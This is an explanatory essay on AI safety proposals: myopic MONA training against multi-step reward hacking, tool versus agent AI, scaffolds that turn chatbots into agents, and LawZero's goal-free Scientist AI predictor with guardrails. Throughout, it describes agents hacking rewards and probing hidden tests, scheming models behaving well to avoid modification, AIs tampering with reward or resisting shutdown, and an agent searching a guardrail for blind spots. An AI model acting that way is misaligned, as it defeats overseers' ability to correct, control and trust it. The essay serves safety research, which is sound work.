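Another MONA theorem shows that the agent becomes optimal if approval measures how much reward a perfect agent would go on to earn. But if the reward has a flaw, a perfect agent would exploit it, and the approval would include the value of the hack. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who gave approval this way would approve of blocking the camera, because it lets the agent score twice.

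The same problem appears when approval comes from actual outcomes. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish the task after the agent's step, and used the copy's score as approval for the step. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy, and the hacking returned. This happened even though the copy never changed, so the agent could not cooperate with its future self. The causal diagram now had a path from the agent's action, through later events, to its approval.

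Developers can choose approval methods between human foresight and full outcome rewards. This table lists the researchers' examples in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Where approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Excludes benefits that the overseer cannot foresee |
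| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, judges the step | May reward a hack without revealing it |
| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Recreates ordinary RL |

Traders in a prediction market make money by predicting the reward correctly, whatever causes it. If they notice that an agent has set up a hack, they will predict a high reward, and the overseer may approve the step without learning why the forecast is high. Better forecasts make MONA safer only if the overseer also understands how the good result would come about.

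### Learning approval from examples

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the game, which nobody has for a real job. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace that approval with one learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

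| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The results for ordinary RL and perfect approval come from data the original team released, so they confirm what those files contain but do not replicate the experiments. The result for learned approval comes from a single run by Heath.

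The gap between 99.9% and 11.9% is not a good measure of how much imperfect approval hurts performance, because the agents had very different amounts of training. With a limit of 50 steps per game, 1,536 steps is only about 31 full-length games, while a million steps is about 20,000. An agent with perfect approval might also have failed most of the time after so little training. Heath also changed the neural network and other parts of the set-up, which makes the comparison less direct. To estimate the effect of imperfect approval, a researcher would need to train both agents for the same large number of steps and repeat each run several times.

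The absence of hacking is equally hard to interpret. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than scoring once, so an agent that usually fails to score even once has little chance to hack. Heath acknowledges that longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

The learned approval also required someone to be able to recognize hacks, because its second classifier learned from examples labelled as hacks. MONA is supposed to work without that ability. Recognizing hacks is easy in a game with one known trick. If developers could label the hacks of a much more capable system just as reliably, they could penalize those hacks directly and would have less need for MONA.

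### Choosing the size of a step

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote honest tests and then wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code helped discourage this. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, since the agent earns approval for the same answer that misleads the overseer.

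The length of a step therefore matters. Lindner recommended the longest period in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For example, a developer might stop a research agent after an hour and ask whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Longer steps give the agent more room to find clever solutions, but also more room to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a strongly superhuman system might need very short steps, and that nobody would be sure how short.

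Chatbot training already works somewhat like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate individual answers, and the model learns to write answers that earn higher ratings. Lindner regards this as close to MONA, with each answer counting as one step. The difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning becomes important when developers train agents on long jobs and reward them for the final result.

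The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacks before the hacks did serious harm, so the possible loss of performance was not worth it. They recommended closer monitoring instead, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary RL, because a capable agent might learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor. They made an exception for cases where a developer could not tolerate even a few disguised failures.

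Systems have become far more capable since early 2025. The exploits METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions gathered information about hidden tests, which is the kind of preparation multi-step hacking requires. METR detected them, so the case does not show that monitoring has failed, but it makes the researchers' advice less reassuring than it was when they gave it.

### Long-term goals despite short-term training

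A deeper objection is that an agent can plan far ahead even if training rewards it one step at a time. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue, and approves because it seems likely to sell well. The overseer does not realize that the finished book would be propaganda for AI, so the overseer's approval rewards the first step of a long, harmful plan.

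Lindner accepts that a scheming agent of this kind could earn the highest possible approval, but he doubts that training would produce one, because training improves a model through many small changes, and each change has to earn more approval than the behaviour it replaces. An agent that already had a long-term plan could choose steps that look good and also serve the plan, but MONA does little to reward a model without such a plan for developing one.

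Filan replied that small changes could still lead to a bad outcome. An AI might propose a company structure that the overseer correctly expects to be profitable, without seeing that the profits would come from misconduct. If each slightly worse structure would earn slightly more, the overseer's approval will push the AI toward worse structures. This requires an overseer who foresees the profits but not the misconduct, since one who foresaw neither would not reward the plan and one who foresaw both would reject it.

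Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely when people imagine the steps for themselves. It seems more likely when an agent delegates. If an agent hires a contractor or starts another program, the overseer may be confident that the work will get done but not know how. Filan suggests that developers could forbid the overseer from approving such steps, but notes that it is hard to say what counts as delegating to another optimizer, since even a conversation with a friend might.

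Long-term goals may also come from the approval itself. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. He thinks this applies even to short episodes if their purpose is to make the model good at long-term optimization. MONA fits that description because it rewards each step for how well it serves the rest of the task. A model could also get goals from its earlier training on human text or from the character its developers tried to give it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and, citing Ngo, warn that a model may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

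There is some evidence that MONA can remove a system's existing bad behaviour. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It learned to do the task as intended in about as many training steps as a new network needed. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera. But the network was simple and could not hide its habits. A capable model with a long-term goal might behave well during training to avoid modification, and the experiment can't show how MONA would affect such a model.

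Ngo's objection therefore limits how much safety we can expect from MONA, but does not refute the approach. MONA weakens one source of selection for coherent agency, the reward for arranging events many steps ahead. It does not remove the influence of human text, and the model must still understand the long-term effects of its actions.

### The missing test on current agents

There is still little evidence from language models. No one appears to have published a test of MONA on current agents doing long tasks, and Heath's extension uses only the gridworld. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method in more realistic settings, but the agents available when they started were too poor at finding sensible strategies for RL to improve. He expected such experiments to have become much easier since.

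One practical obstacle is that the approval would be expensive to produce, as Lindner said. Myopic training saves some computation because it does not pass rewards back through a long task, but an overseer has to judge every step. Lindner suggests that researchers start with a job they actually want an agent to do well, then compare ways of giving approval. For instance, they could train copies of one current model on day-long software projects, using ordinary RL for one copy and hour-long MONA steps for another. Experts who had not supplied the approval could then judge the finished software and look for harmful plans that spanned several steps.

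## Can AI be deployed as a tool rather than an agent?

Process-based training and MONA change how a model learns. A developer can also restrict what the finished system does. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people use much more capable AI in the same way. The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals.

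He compared the instructions that a tool and an agent follow:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim | Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim |
| Step 2 | Explain that action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate choosing an action from executing it in most software, and leave out the execution. Such a program would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive its user. He distrusted agents with carefully designed goals because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 leading experts had checked the design. With a tool, people could test possible goals before any agent acted on them.

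With tool AI, a person decides what to do after each answer, so the designer has less reason to build a system that stays on course through many actions. The market pressure to build agents remains. To the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals, Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would not bother with carefully designed goals either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a fair answer to the charity, but in giving it Karnofsky concedes that the availability of a safe tool will not stop anyone from building an agent.

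### Is advice safer than action?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. The system needs a rule for choosing what to tell the user, and a bad rule can make its advice harmful. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system looks for an answer that will bring that about. It might tell the patient, accurately, that they will soon die. If the patient then commits suicide in despair, that outcome satisfies the request, because the disease is gone and no money was spent on treatment.

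This objection applies to a system that chooses its words for their effect, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. But developers now train chatbots on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests scoring advice by how good the result would be if the client followed it. In an invented example, advice A is worth 10 if followed but has a 20% chance of persuading the client, while advice B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. Training on actual results favours B, which averages 5.4 against 2 for A, and rewards any trick that makes the advice more persuasive. Under Drexler's rule, A scores 10 and B scores 6, and persuasiveness earns nothing. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing but harmful.

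Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a very capable tool's advice. If it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. A user who follows the recommendation on trust is just carrying out the tool's plan, so requiring the user's approval adds delay but little protection.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best advice a tool can give may sometimes be to give it more control. The argument concerns a system that must find the best plan using everything its owner controls, which includes one of the owner's most powerful resources, the AI itself. If asked how to cut a factory's energy bill, the AI might correctly recommend that the factory let it run the machines. The owner can refuse, but loses the savings each time.

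### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different limit. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service could act, for instance by driving a car to a destination the passenger chooses, but it would not go on to pursue other aims. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually perform any task without any single system having to do everything. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services.

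He argues that strong optimization can make such systems safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers have removed everything that doesn't make it faster. Similarly, a developer could score a service roughly as follows:

score = value of the result − cost of resources used − cost of side effects

If a translation system is rewarded only for results within its task's limits, a plan to acquire influence next year earns it nothing, and the computing power used on the plan counts against it. Drexler's proposal thus removes the training reward for pursuing broad goals over long periods. He also expected AI services to weaken the market pressure for general agents, since customers who could already buy every service would gain little from one.

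Shah doubted the second claim because systems trained as a whole tend to overtake those built from separate parts, a trend Ought later described. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a unified agent to outperform those services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Language models have since supported Shah's view on generality. One model can translate, summarize and write code, whereas Drexler had imagined a specialized system for each task. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that this weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex. He also acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still saw a world of AI services, because people mostly gave these general models specific tasks.

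### Would the services add up to an agent?

A collection of services may be incoherent even if each service is coherent. Suppose three services advise a firm on how to ship goods. The first ranks rail above road and road above air. The second ranks road above air and air above rail, and the third ranks air above rail and rail above road. If the firm decides by majority vote, rail beats road, road beats air, and air beats rail. This is the same kind of cycle as in the fruit example, although no single service has cyclic preferences.

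Drexler points out that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. He adds that services can compete, and that one can look for flaws in a plan another proposes. A client can consult either, which would be impossible if they were really a single agent. Services that act as fixed functions, always giving the same output for the same input, can't negotiate with one another or adapt in order to collude.

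People can still arrange services into an agent. Drexler's scheme includes a service that coordinates the others, and if that coordinator has a single goal and controls the rest, the cycle disappears. He accepts that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He recommends studying further how to avoid this.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, pressed this point in the discussion below Shah's summary. He asked why someone in a hurry wouldn't assemble an agent from the available services. He imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service would stop after producing the plan, but the plan could involve deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah answered that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service. That seemed easier to inspect and correct, though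 he couldn't say exactly why. He agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Drexler is right that a collection of services need not behave like an agent. But whether it does depends on how people connect the services, and a firm that wants a job finished has good reason to connect them to pursue one goal.

### How a scaffold restores agency

A scaffold can turn even a single question-answering model into an agent. Suppose a model can only write text, and a programmer wants it to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The programmer writes a short program that repeats these steps:

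1. Send the model the goal, the notes so far and a list of permitted commands, and ask for the next command.
2. Carry out the command that the model writes.
3. Add the command and its result to the notes.
4. Return to step 1, unless the model has written "finished".

In the first round, the model outputs a request to run the shop's tests, and the scaffold records that 3 of 40 failed. In the second, it outputs a request to open the payment code. It then proposes a correction and requests another test run. All 40 tests pass, and the model writes "finished". Each of these five separate answers would have been harmless advice if a person had been reading it. The notes preserved the goal from one answer to the next, and the loop replaced Karnofsky's "explain the action" with "carry out the action".

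In June 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

Even if a developer releases a model as a tool, other people can run it as an agent. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can write a scaffold, a program that calls the model in a loop and carries out its commands. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can limit the number of requests or watch for automated use, but each request may look like an ordinary question. The scaffold's owner can require approval before each command, but can remove that requirement just as easily.

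The quality of an agent built by adding a scaffold to a model still depends on the model. A model that makes frequent mistakes will soon go off course, and training on long tasks teaches it to notice and correct them. A developer that avoids such training makes its model less useful for building agents. However, language models have already learned from human text how people pursue goals, and a scaffold can make use of this. Proposals such as Scientist AI aim to keep a model from imitating that behavior by training a predictor that has no goals of its own.

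### Why agents have an advantage

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools because people are too slow to approve every action and because a system that can choose its own actions also learns better.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one part of a process can't be sped up, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most 1/s times as fast, where s is that part's share of the original time. In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, a system could become at most twice as fast if a human overseer accounted for half of the original delay. The table applies the law to a hypothetical job that takes an AI 50 minutes and needs 10 minutes of human approval.

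| Speed of the AI | Time with approval | Time without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

At the AI's original speed, removing the approval saves a sixth of the time. When the AI is 100 times faster, removing the approval makes the job 21 times faster. Human approval therefore becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as AI improves, even if people take no longer to give it.

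Human approval can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and picked among them. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen argues that a system learns more efficiently when it can choose its data, because some data are far more informative than others. Suppose a system wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 measurements. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time by testing the middle, and needs only about 10, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the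 number of measurements falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Branwen finds similar advantages in systems that choose which part of an image to examine, how long to think about a problem, or how to design their own networks. AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself.

Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act whenever action doesn't help. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It is also a claim about performance, not safety.

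The argument about learning uses a very broad sense of agency. A system that decides which part of a photograph to examine is choosing an action, but it isn't pursuing a goal in the world over time. A developer could let a model choose its own computations, or run experiments in a sealed simulation, and still leave every outside action to people. Branwen's examples show that tools without any freedom will be worse, but they don't show that the best systems must be coherent agents. Leaving outside actions to people is hardest when the useful data come only from acting in the world, as when a robot learns to grip objects.

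### The agents of 2026

Coding agents support the argument about speed. They read files, edit code and run tests many times during one job, and a programmer who had to approve every command would lose much of the benefit. Reviewing the finished change is more practical. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories make AIs agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

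The evidence on learning is more mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Branwen because it learned to write longer answers, which amounts to choosing to use more computation. But it started from a model that had learned by predicting fixed text, with no choice over what it read. Some researchers therefore expect large predictive models to supply most of the intelligence, with agents as a thinner layer on top. For research agents, a fair test would give two copies of one model the same computing budget, then let one choose its own experiments while people choose the other's.

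The same freedom can help an agent cheat. In the case METR found, GPT-5.6 Sol chose submissions for what they would reveal about the hidden tests, using the same ability that Branwen expects to make agents better learners.

### Where people still make the decisions

Tool-like use remains competitive where the answer is the product, as in translation, or where checking costs little compared with a mistake. A firm gains from reviewing an AI's work when

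error rate × chance of catching an error × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose an agent gets 5% of expense claims wrong, each error costs $200, and an accountant catches 60% of the errors by spending a dollar's worth of time on each claim. A review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, so it is worth doing. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, a review saves only 60 cents and the firm will drop it. These numbers are invented, but the agents in *SaaS-Bench* were inconsistent enough that many such reviews should still save more than they cost.

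The calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the firm. It also assumes the accountant stays alert, but people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking. Branwen compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking.

AI is more likely to remain a tool where decisions are slow and the stakes are high. Drexler points out that law and ethics already require people to approve experiments and treatments in medical research. He also argues that a machine may have to make the fast response to an attack, but that people have time to decide strategy by choosing among options that AI has prepared. Agents have replaced tools where speed decides the outcome, as in high-frequency trading, and where nobody wants to make each choice. YouTube, for example, moved from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to choosing videos by reinforcement learning.

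Voluntary restraint is therefore weakest where agents are most profitable. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, argues that developers should avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They could still build many useful products. A program that predicts protein shapes can be highly intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent but respond only when asked.

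If Aguirre's proposal bound every competitor, it would remove the market pressure that Karnofsky's and Drexler's leave in place, because no firm could win customers by selling the forbidden combination. Binding every competitor would probably require legal limits on autonomy. Scaffolds make such limits harder to draw, because a capable chatbot already has two of the three properties and a customer can add the third with a short program. The limits would therefore have to cover what people build around the model as well as the model at release.

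## Can a powerful predictor be trained without goals of its own?

A scaffold can turn a chatbot into an agent partly because the chatbot's model has learned from human text how people pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a model that has no goals for a scaffold to exploit. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens next. If a doctor asked whether a drug would cure a patient, the system might give a probability of 80%.

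### Two sources of unwanted goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces unwanted goals to the two main ways of training AI, imitation and reward maximization. Some of the people a model learns to imitate have harmful goals. A prompt may lead the model to write as one of them would, and so to act on a goal that isn't in the prompt. A model trained by imitation could still exceed human ability, because it learns from a vast number of people and its owner can run many fast copies at once.

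Bengio and colleagues explain the danger of rewards with the example of a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear has grown, it can take the fish from its trainer. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable agent might work out that it could change the number directly. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed. This argument applies to an agent that values the reward itself. RL doesn't always produce such an agent, but the study of o3's training showed that RL can push a model toward valuing reward.

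LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits.

### Three components of agency

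*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The paper argues that removing any one of the three makes a system much less dangerous. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove as much goal-directedness as it can.

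On this account, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only learns to sort observations into the right categories is not. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that a program trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess-playing agent if its owner relabelled the classifications as moves, even though nothing inside the program had changed.

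The objection shows how easily a predictor can become part of an agent, which LawZero accepts. It does not show that the classifier would misjudge moves on purpose, as a classifier with its own goal might if it rated a bad move highly to make one player lose. LawZero makes the narrower claim that training can produce a predictor that never distorts its answers to serve a goal.

### Predicting by weighing theories

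*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for this claim. The predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating initial beliefs, called the prior, on all the available data. The prior gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories of a disease start out equally likely. A trial then produces a result that had an 80% chance under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, so the theories now have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a new drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 40% chance under the second, the prediction is

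0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

An ambitious scientist might want to run another trial to settle which of two theories is right. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would have no such drive and would keep averaging the two.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the theories it can represent and the data, and not on the effects the answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

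No computer could calculate this posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. Its training objective reaches zero only when the network matches the posterior exactly. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Explainer doesn't have to be reliable, because the predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. People can also read the statements to see what an answer is based on.

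### One sentence stored in two ways

Ordinary training gives a model text without marking which parts are true. If the internet filled with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model that learned from them would tend to repeat the claim. Scientist AI's training data would instead record who said what, which LawZero calls contextualization. The table shows how contextualization handles a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ.

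| Form | Statement | How training treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² | As true, because the FAQ did say this |
| Fact | The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² | As unknown, so the predictor must estimate its probability |

Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as known facts, and everything else enters as a claim. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons they made it. The predictor can then learn that people often say water boils at 100 °C because it does, and that people say the Earth is flat for other reasons. A user who wants the truth asks a question in the factual form, because a question in the form of a claim would only reveal what somebody is likely to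 say.

This would work only if the predictor learned that the factual form means "this is true" and not, for instance, "educated people believe this". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the right meaning because one fact can explain thousands of separate claims, measurements and translations more simply than a separate motive for each speaker can. That is plausible in science but less certain in subjects such as people's intentions, where the data contain many claims and almost no verified facts. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, and they specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

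A related problem is that a network may contain information that does not show up in its answers. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that Scientist AI might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that a hidden process in the network could in principle give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, and it relies on a separate argument that training is unlikely to produce such a process.

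### Training that ignores consequences

The most important rule for training is consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour one predictor over another because of what happens when people use its answers. Rewarding accuracy can break this rule if forecasts influence events.

Suppose that a forecast can cause a run on a bank. If the predictor publishes a 20% chance that the bank will fail, customers stay calm and the chance is in fact 20%. If it publishes 95%, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are correct, but a standard measure of error, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. A developer who scored predictors on what happened after they published their forecasts would therefore reward the one that caused the run, because the run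 made the outcome easier to predict.

Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data collected beforehand. Later events could affect only future versions, by being added to their training data. Developers also could not choose between versions based on their performance after release, for example by keeping the one customers liked most. These rules are stricter than MONA's, which let an overseer approve a step for its expected results.

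Bengio and colleagues define the rule formally using symmetry. For example, a counter might move left or right along a line at random, with published forecasts influencing the odds. Every possible future has a mirror image, with left and right swapped, that was equally likely in advance. Training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike, so it cannot favour a predictor that steers the counter to 5 over one that steers it to −5. But it could still favour one that steers the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they have not analysed. They also say the requirement is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour.

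Even with perfect training, someone still has to choose which forecast about the bank to publish, since either would come true if published. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which would follow explicit rules that people can audit, though the forecast it chose would still influence the world. The scaffold might choose the forecast that leads to less harm. To do so, it needs accurate predictions of what would happen if it announced 20% and if it announced 95%. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem.

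### Why coordinated deception is unlikely

Scientist AI would check its own answers with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two probabilities using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds by about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold that answer.

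A dangerous predictor could pass this check only by underestimating the harm its answers could do. For large harms, such as an AI's escape from human oversight, it would have to make many such underestimates, and they would have to fit together. Each one would also move the predictor away from the posterior, which would increase its training error if training included enough questions about harm.

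Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users through gradual influence, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The researchers point out that their theorem doesn't assume the mistakes are independent. In a real neural network they would probably be related, which could greatly change the share of predictors that are dangerous. If a single misunderstanding about emotional dependence caused all 10,000 mistakes, and one predictor in 1,000 had it, that share would be one in 1,000. The example is therefore weak evidence of how rare dangerous predictors are.

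### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering.

The proof sorts possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting values, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

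probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows directly from the definitions and the assumption about C. The theorem is useful only if R and C are both small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm requires coordinated errors, and C to be small because training includes no direct information about which predictors are dangerous.

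A small R would not be enough by itself, because training often finds rare things, such as grammatical English, the example used in the reply to the hot mess research. But a language model learns grammar because grammar helps it predict text, whereas underestimating harm doesn't help Scientist AI predict anything. The argument is therefore considerably stronger than an appeal to rarity, but it could still fail if some feature that improves accuracy also caused a dangerous pattern of errors.

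Researchers could test the assumption that R is small by training many predictors to the same level of error and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the assumption, but the test could not prove it, because a search can miss dangerous predictors.

A simpler result holds without the assumption about C. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach the posterior, so it would be safe if answers based on the posterior were safe. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before it reaches that limit.

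Both results assume that the guardrail works across a long series of answers, as well as for each answer. Suppose every answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.005, far below the threshold, and the effects added up. A thousand answers would raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 150. Developers would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

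Their argument also does not cover:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor
- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- a prior or training data that somebody has manipulated
- questions designed to trick the predictor
- agents that people build from the predictor, or several predictors that interact

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor could satisfy the theorem and still help cause a disaster.

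### Research and guardrails

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists by suggesting theories and estimating which experiments would be informative. It could act as a guardrail for agents that other companies build. It could also help researchers develop more capable AI without relying on agents that might have goals of their own.

As a guardrail, the predictor would assess each action before an agent carried it out. If a coding agent was about to run a script, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the script would create a security risk and block it if that probability exceeded a certain threshold. Safety rules can be ambiguous, so the guardrail would also block an action that was too likely to break at least one plausible reading of them.

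This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI, that nobody can tell by reading a recommended DNA sequence what it will do. A person could ask Scientist AI how likely the resulting protein is to cause harm, and a predictor with no goals of its own would have no reason to hide the danger. The person would still have to trust an estimate they couldn't check, but they would have better grounds for doing so.

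LawZero may have to start with a weaker version. Its 2025 plan was to first adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which is quicker, and later train a predictor from scratch. The adapted guardrail might still be useful, but the 2026 theorem would not apply to it, because the argument excludes predictors that start from an ordinary language model, which has already learned to imitate people.

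### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that people could build an agent from Scientist AI by putting it in a scaffold. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent this. It recommends putting any goals in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, instead of leaving them hidden in the network.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero would have to restrict access to its predictor. It might let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how an agent would behave. Otherwise a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, and get instructions. A second copy of the predictor could screen questions for likely harm. But a government or company that controlled the predictor and wanted an agent could remove these measures.

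LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of the organization's current research. An agent with visible goals would be safer than one with hidden goals. But with these extensions, Scientist AI would weaken selection for coherent agency only during training and leave the market pressure in place.

### When the approximation fails

The predictor will always be an approximation of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power will improve the approximation, so Scientist AI should become safer as it becomes more capable, whereas they think today's systems become more dangerous. In the meantime, the guardrail can allow a margin for error and withhold answers when the predictor is uncertain.

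The accuracy argument concerns the questions people typically ask. Confident mistakes should become rare among these, but a few will remain, and an agent checked by a guardrail may search for them. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a million. An agent that could submit a million different harmful proposals would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The theorem does not cover such attacks, though developers could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

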